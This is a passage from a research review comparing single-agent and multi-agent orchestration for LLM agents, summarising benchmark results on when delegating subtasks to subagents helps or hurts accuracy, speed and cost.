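Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, tested a different kind of orchestration in simulated customer-service conversations for travel booking, Zoom support and insurance claims. One system used LangGraph to follow a flowchart, giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 only the instructions for the current step and using an extra model call to pick the next step when the flowchart branched. The other put the whole flowchart in Claude's prompt and let Claude follow it.

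Each system handled 200 conversations per subject. A Claude judge scored how well each conversation completed the procedure, and the researchers counted a score of 3 or less out of 5 as a failure:

| Subject | Whole procedure in one prompt | External routing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Travel booking | 11.5% | 24.0% |
| Zoom support | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| Insurance claims | 5.0% | 17.0% |

A second judge, GPT-4.1, also rated the single prompt higher on task success, accuracy and consistency in all three subjects. It found almost no difference in how natural the conversations sounded, so the Claude judge may have favoured Claude's unrestricted style.

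Some of the routed conversations got stuck. In travel booking, the system could alternate between assessing the request and gathering information, and in one example it asked the same question three times. In the longer insurance flowchart, wrong transitions made the system skip stages or loop indefinitely.

But this experiment tested scripted routing, not a model that splits tasks and writes briefs. For delegation, it mainly supports Anthropic's advice against dividing work that depends on shared context. The single prompt cost 30–40% more because the program sent the whole flowchart with every call.

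### Tasks that come apart

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their later version covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. All the designs had the same tools and the same maximum number of iterations in total. This table shows the design with a central orchestrator:

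| Benchmark | Single-agent score | Relative change with an orchestrator |
|---|---:|---:|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| Software bugs | 52.2% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% |

The financial score rose from 34.9% to 63.1% because the work divided naturally. One subagent could study regulation and news while others read company filings and assessed the effects on operations. The Minecraft score fell from 56.8% to 28.2%. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The orchestrator used three subagents for this task, but only the third did anything necessary. The other two looked up the recipe, which was instant, and checked the inventory, which every agent could already see.

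Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. This threshold is uncertain because they calculate it by dividing one regression coefficient by another, and one of the two isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The orchestrator clearly helped on only one of the three benchmarks with single-agent scores below 45%. It did worse than the single agent on all three above 45%, but two of the drops were tiny. High single-agent accuracy is a reason to doubt that delegation will help, but low accuracy is only a weak reason to expect a benefit.

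In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to define more exactly which tasks can be split. They represent a run as a dependency graph whose nodes are steps rather than subtasks. A "bridge" is an arrow whose removal would split the graph into two unconnected parts. If the task is to compare two hotels' prices, each search may connect to the comparison only through the price it finds. Those two connections are bridges, and they divide the task into three parts. In debugging, a late step may depend on many of the files and test results seen earlier, so there may be no bridge at which to divide the task.

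They compared a single agent with three existing multi-agent methods and their own, SAIGE, which tries to create subagents only at bridges. These are the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Task | Single agent | Three existing methods | SAIGE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Command-line work | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 | 75.5 |
| Building a code repository | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 | 49.2 |
| Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 | 55.2 |
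| Everyday tasks | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 | 71.8 |

All the existing methods did worse than a single agent on both kinds of coding, but most did better on research and everyday tasks. The pattern was the same with GPT-5.6 Luna. This fits the theory, but Yuan and colleagues identified the bridges only after the runs had finished, whereas in practice an orchestrator has to predict where they are.

When a method split a task where there was no real bridge, the work could stall because a subagent was waiting for information that never arrived. On the everyday tasks, avoiding false splits seemed to matter more than finding every possible split.

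Adding more agents didn't always help either. SAIGE's score on everyday tasks rose from 62.5 with a limit of two agents to 69.3 with three and 71.8 with four, then fell to 67.3 with five and 64.0 with six. Those tasks averaged 2.8 bridges, or about four parts, so a fifth or sixth agent probably had little useful work to do.

Apart from any effect on accuracy, parallel subagents may finish sooner than a single agent, depending on how much of the task can be split. Suppose a task takes one agent 60 minutes, and 40 minutes of that work can be split evenly among four subagents. If writing briefs and combining replies takes five minutes, the job takes $20 + 10 + 5 = 35$ minutes. If only ten minutes of the work can be split, it takes $50 + 2.5 + 5 = 57.5$ minutes, a saving of just 2.5 minutes.

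Reported speed gains also need to be compared with a single agent's run time. *SwarmBench* divides the total time of all model and tool calls by the time the run took. A ratio of three means that many calls overlapped, but a single agent would not necessarily have taken three times as long, because it wouldn't have needed the briefs and might not have repeated work that two subagents both did.

### Too much material for one context

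Another argument for delegation is that subagents keep irrelevant history out of each other's contexts. Yuan and colleagues show that splitting a run at a true bridge, where only one result passes between the two parts, can't increase the total context that the agents read. For example, if every step rereads all the earlier ones, a 100-step run rereads $99 \times 100 / 2 = 4{,}950$ steps. Two 50-step runs reread 2,450 steps, plus the shared result at most 50 times. The proof assumes that the orchestrator knows the right split in advance, and it doesn't count briefs or allow for summarising the history.

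How much delegation helps depends on the size of the context window. *OrchBench* (2026) simulated 50 sets of dependent tasks, with one agent and with several. With a 16,000-token window, the single agent had to compress its history repeatedly, and using several agents raised the quality score by 0.302. With 128,000 tokens, the advantage fell to 0.007, and the single agent did better on several sizes of task set. These results come from simulations, so the exact numbers may not apply to real agents, but they suggest that larger windows remove one of the main reasons to delegate.

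To see whether delegation helps when a context is cluttered rather than full, Tran and Kiela deliberately damaged the text that Qwen3-30B received:

- When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single model remained ahead of the sequential system. At 70%, the sequential system was clearly better.
- When they masked tokens, the results were similar, with the sequential system ahead only at 70%.
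- When they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, both systems got worse, but the single model stayed ahead.
- When they deleted tokens, the single model was slightly ahead even at the highest level.

Delegation therefore helped when much of the input was corrupted, but some irrelevant text wasn't enough to make it worthwhile. Real histories rarely have 70% of their words replaced at random, so it's hard to say how much old tool output would make delegation worthwhile.

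### Answers that someone can check

Delegation can also provide an independent check. This is most valuable when the checker can compare an answer with external evidence, such as a test result or an official document.

Kim and colleagues found that a central orchestrator contained errors better than a group of agents that never saw one another's work. They estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused, relative to a value of 1 for a single agent. The orchestrated system scored 4.4 and the isolated agents 17.2, so a single agent still avoided most of these failures. However, the measure didn't significantly predict final scores once the researchers accounted for other factors.

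The value of a check changes as the model improves. Suppose a checker rejects 90% of wrong answers but also 10% of correct ones:

| Drafts that are correct | Drafts the checker rejects | Rejected drafts that were correct |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 42% | 14% |
| 80% | 26% | 31% |
| 95% | 14% | 68% |

The checker is equally good in every row, but when 95% of drafts are correct, most of its objections are mistaken. A second attempt may produce another correct answer, so the check can still raise accuracy, but much of the extra work is unnecessary. If the writer accepts every objection, some correct answers will become wrong. This could be one reason multi-agent gains shrink as models improve.

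The orchestrator also has to combine the subagents' replies, and good replies are of limited use if it can't tell which one is right. In *SwarmBench*, a language model consistently scored orchestrators lower on combining replies than on splitting tasks or assigning subagents. Weaker models had particular trouble combining replies.

### The capability floor

A weak model may orchestrate so badly that adding subagents makes the result worse.

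Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026), in *The Harness Effect*, tested whether six models could delegate reliably. The scores are task-completion rates as judged by other language models:

| Orchestrator | Delegation score |
|---|---:|
| Palmyra X6 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.70 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.58 |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.42 |

The researchers work for Writer, the AI company that makes both the software they tested and the top-scoring model, Palmyra X6. That is a reason to be careful about the top ranking, but it doesn't explain the large differences among other companies' models. A bigger problem is that the whole evaluation had only 22 tasks in nine areas, so each delegation score probably comes from only a few tasks.

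Ali and colleagues also did not test these tasks without delegation, so their results show which models could use subagents but not whether the subagents improved the answers. The software cut the average cost per task by 41% in the rest of the evaluation, but it changed many things besides delegation, including caching and how it shortened old history.

*SwarmBench* gives better evidence that an orchestrator needs a minimum level of ability, because it tested ten orchestrators with the same six models available as subagents. Average scores ranged from 25.2 with Qwen3-30B as orchestrator to 50.5 with GPT-5.4. On a task that required downloading a set of files, Qwen3-30B's team scored 21.7, lower than any of the six subagent models scored working alone (33.5 to 45.7).

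Even a much simpler orchestrating job can be too hard for some models. In *SwarmResearch* (2026), the orchestrator only had to choose which earlier attempt a coding subagent should build on, and had no way to write briefs. MiniMax-M2.5 still struggled, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the orchestrator and kept MiniMax-M2.5 for the subagents.

However, a strong model isn't always good at deciding when to delegate, even if it can write good briefs for subtasks. Ding and colleagues ranked eight models on the quality of their delegation decisions combined with the resulting gains in performance and efficiency. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated on almost every task that didn't need it and came sixth, while Claude Sonnet 5 came seventh.

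*Singularity-Bench* (2026) found that the same requirement could help one strong model and hurt another. Its agents had to improve a server for running AI models, and their score was the income it would earn per hour of processor time. When subagents were optional, neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6.1 Sol used any. The researchers then required at least five subagent tasks, with the same overall budget:

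| Model | Working alone | With required subagents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $7.31 | $10.32 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $9.70 | $2.09 |

When it worked alone, GPT-6.1 Sol earned most of its income by rebuilding the server's engine. With subagents, it kept the original design and assigned them small code changes. The subagents couldn't use the graphics processors, so every experiment had to go through the orchestrator. The orchestrator used about 28% of its tool calls for coordination and completed only 8 full-length tests, compared with 21 when it worked alone.

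These results compare individual runs, so the size of the differences might change if the runs were repeated. But Opus 5.5 did better when it had to use subagents, which shows that a model given the choice can also delegate too little. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the requirement replaced a successful approach with many small jobs that all had to wait for the same agent to test them.
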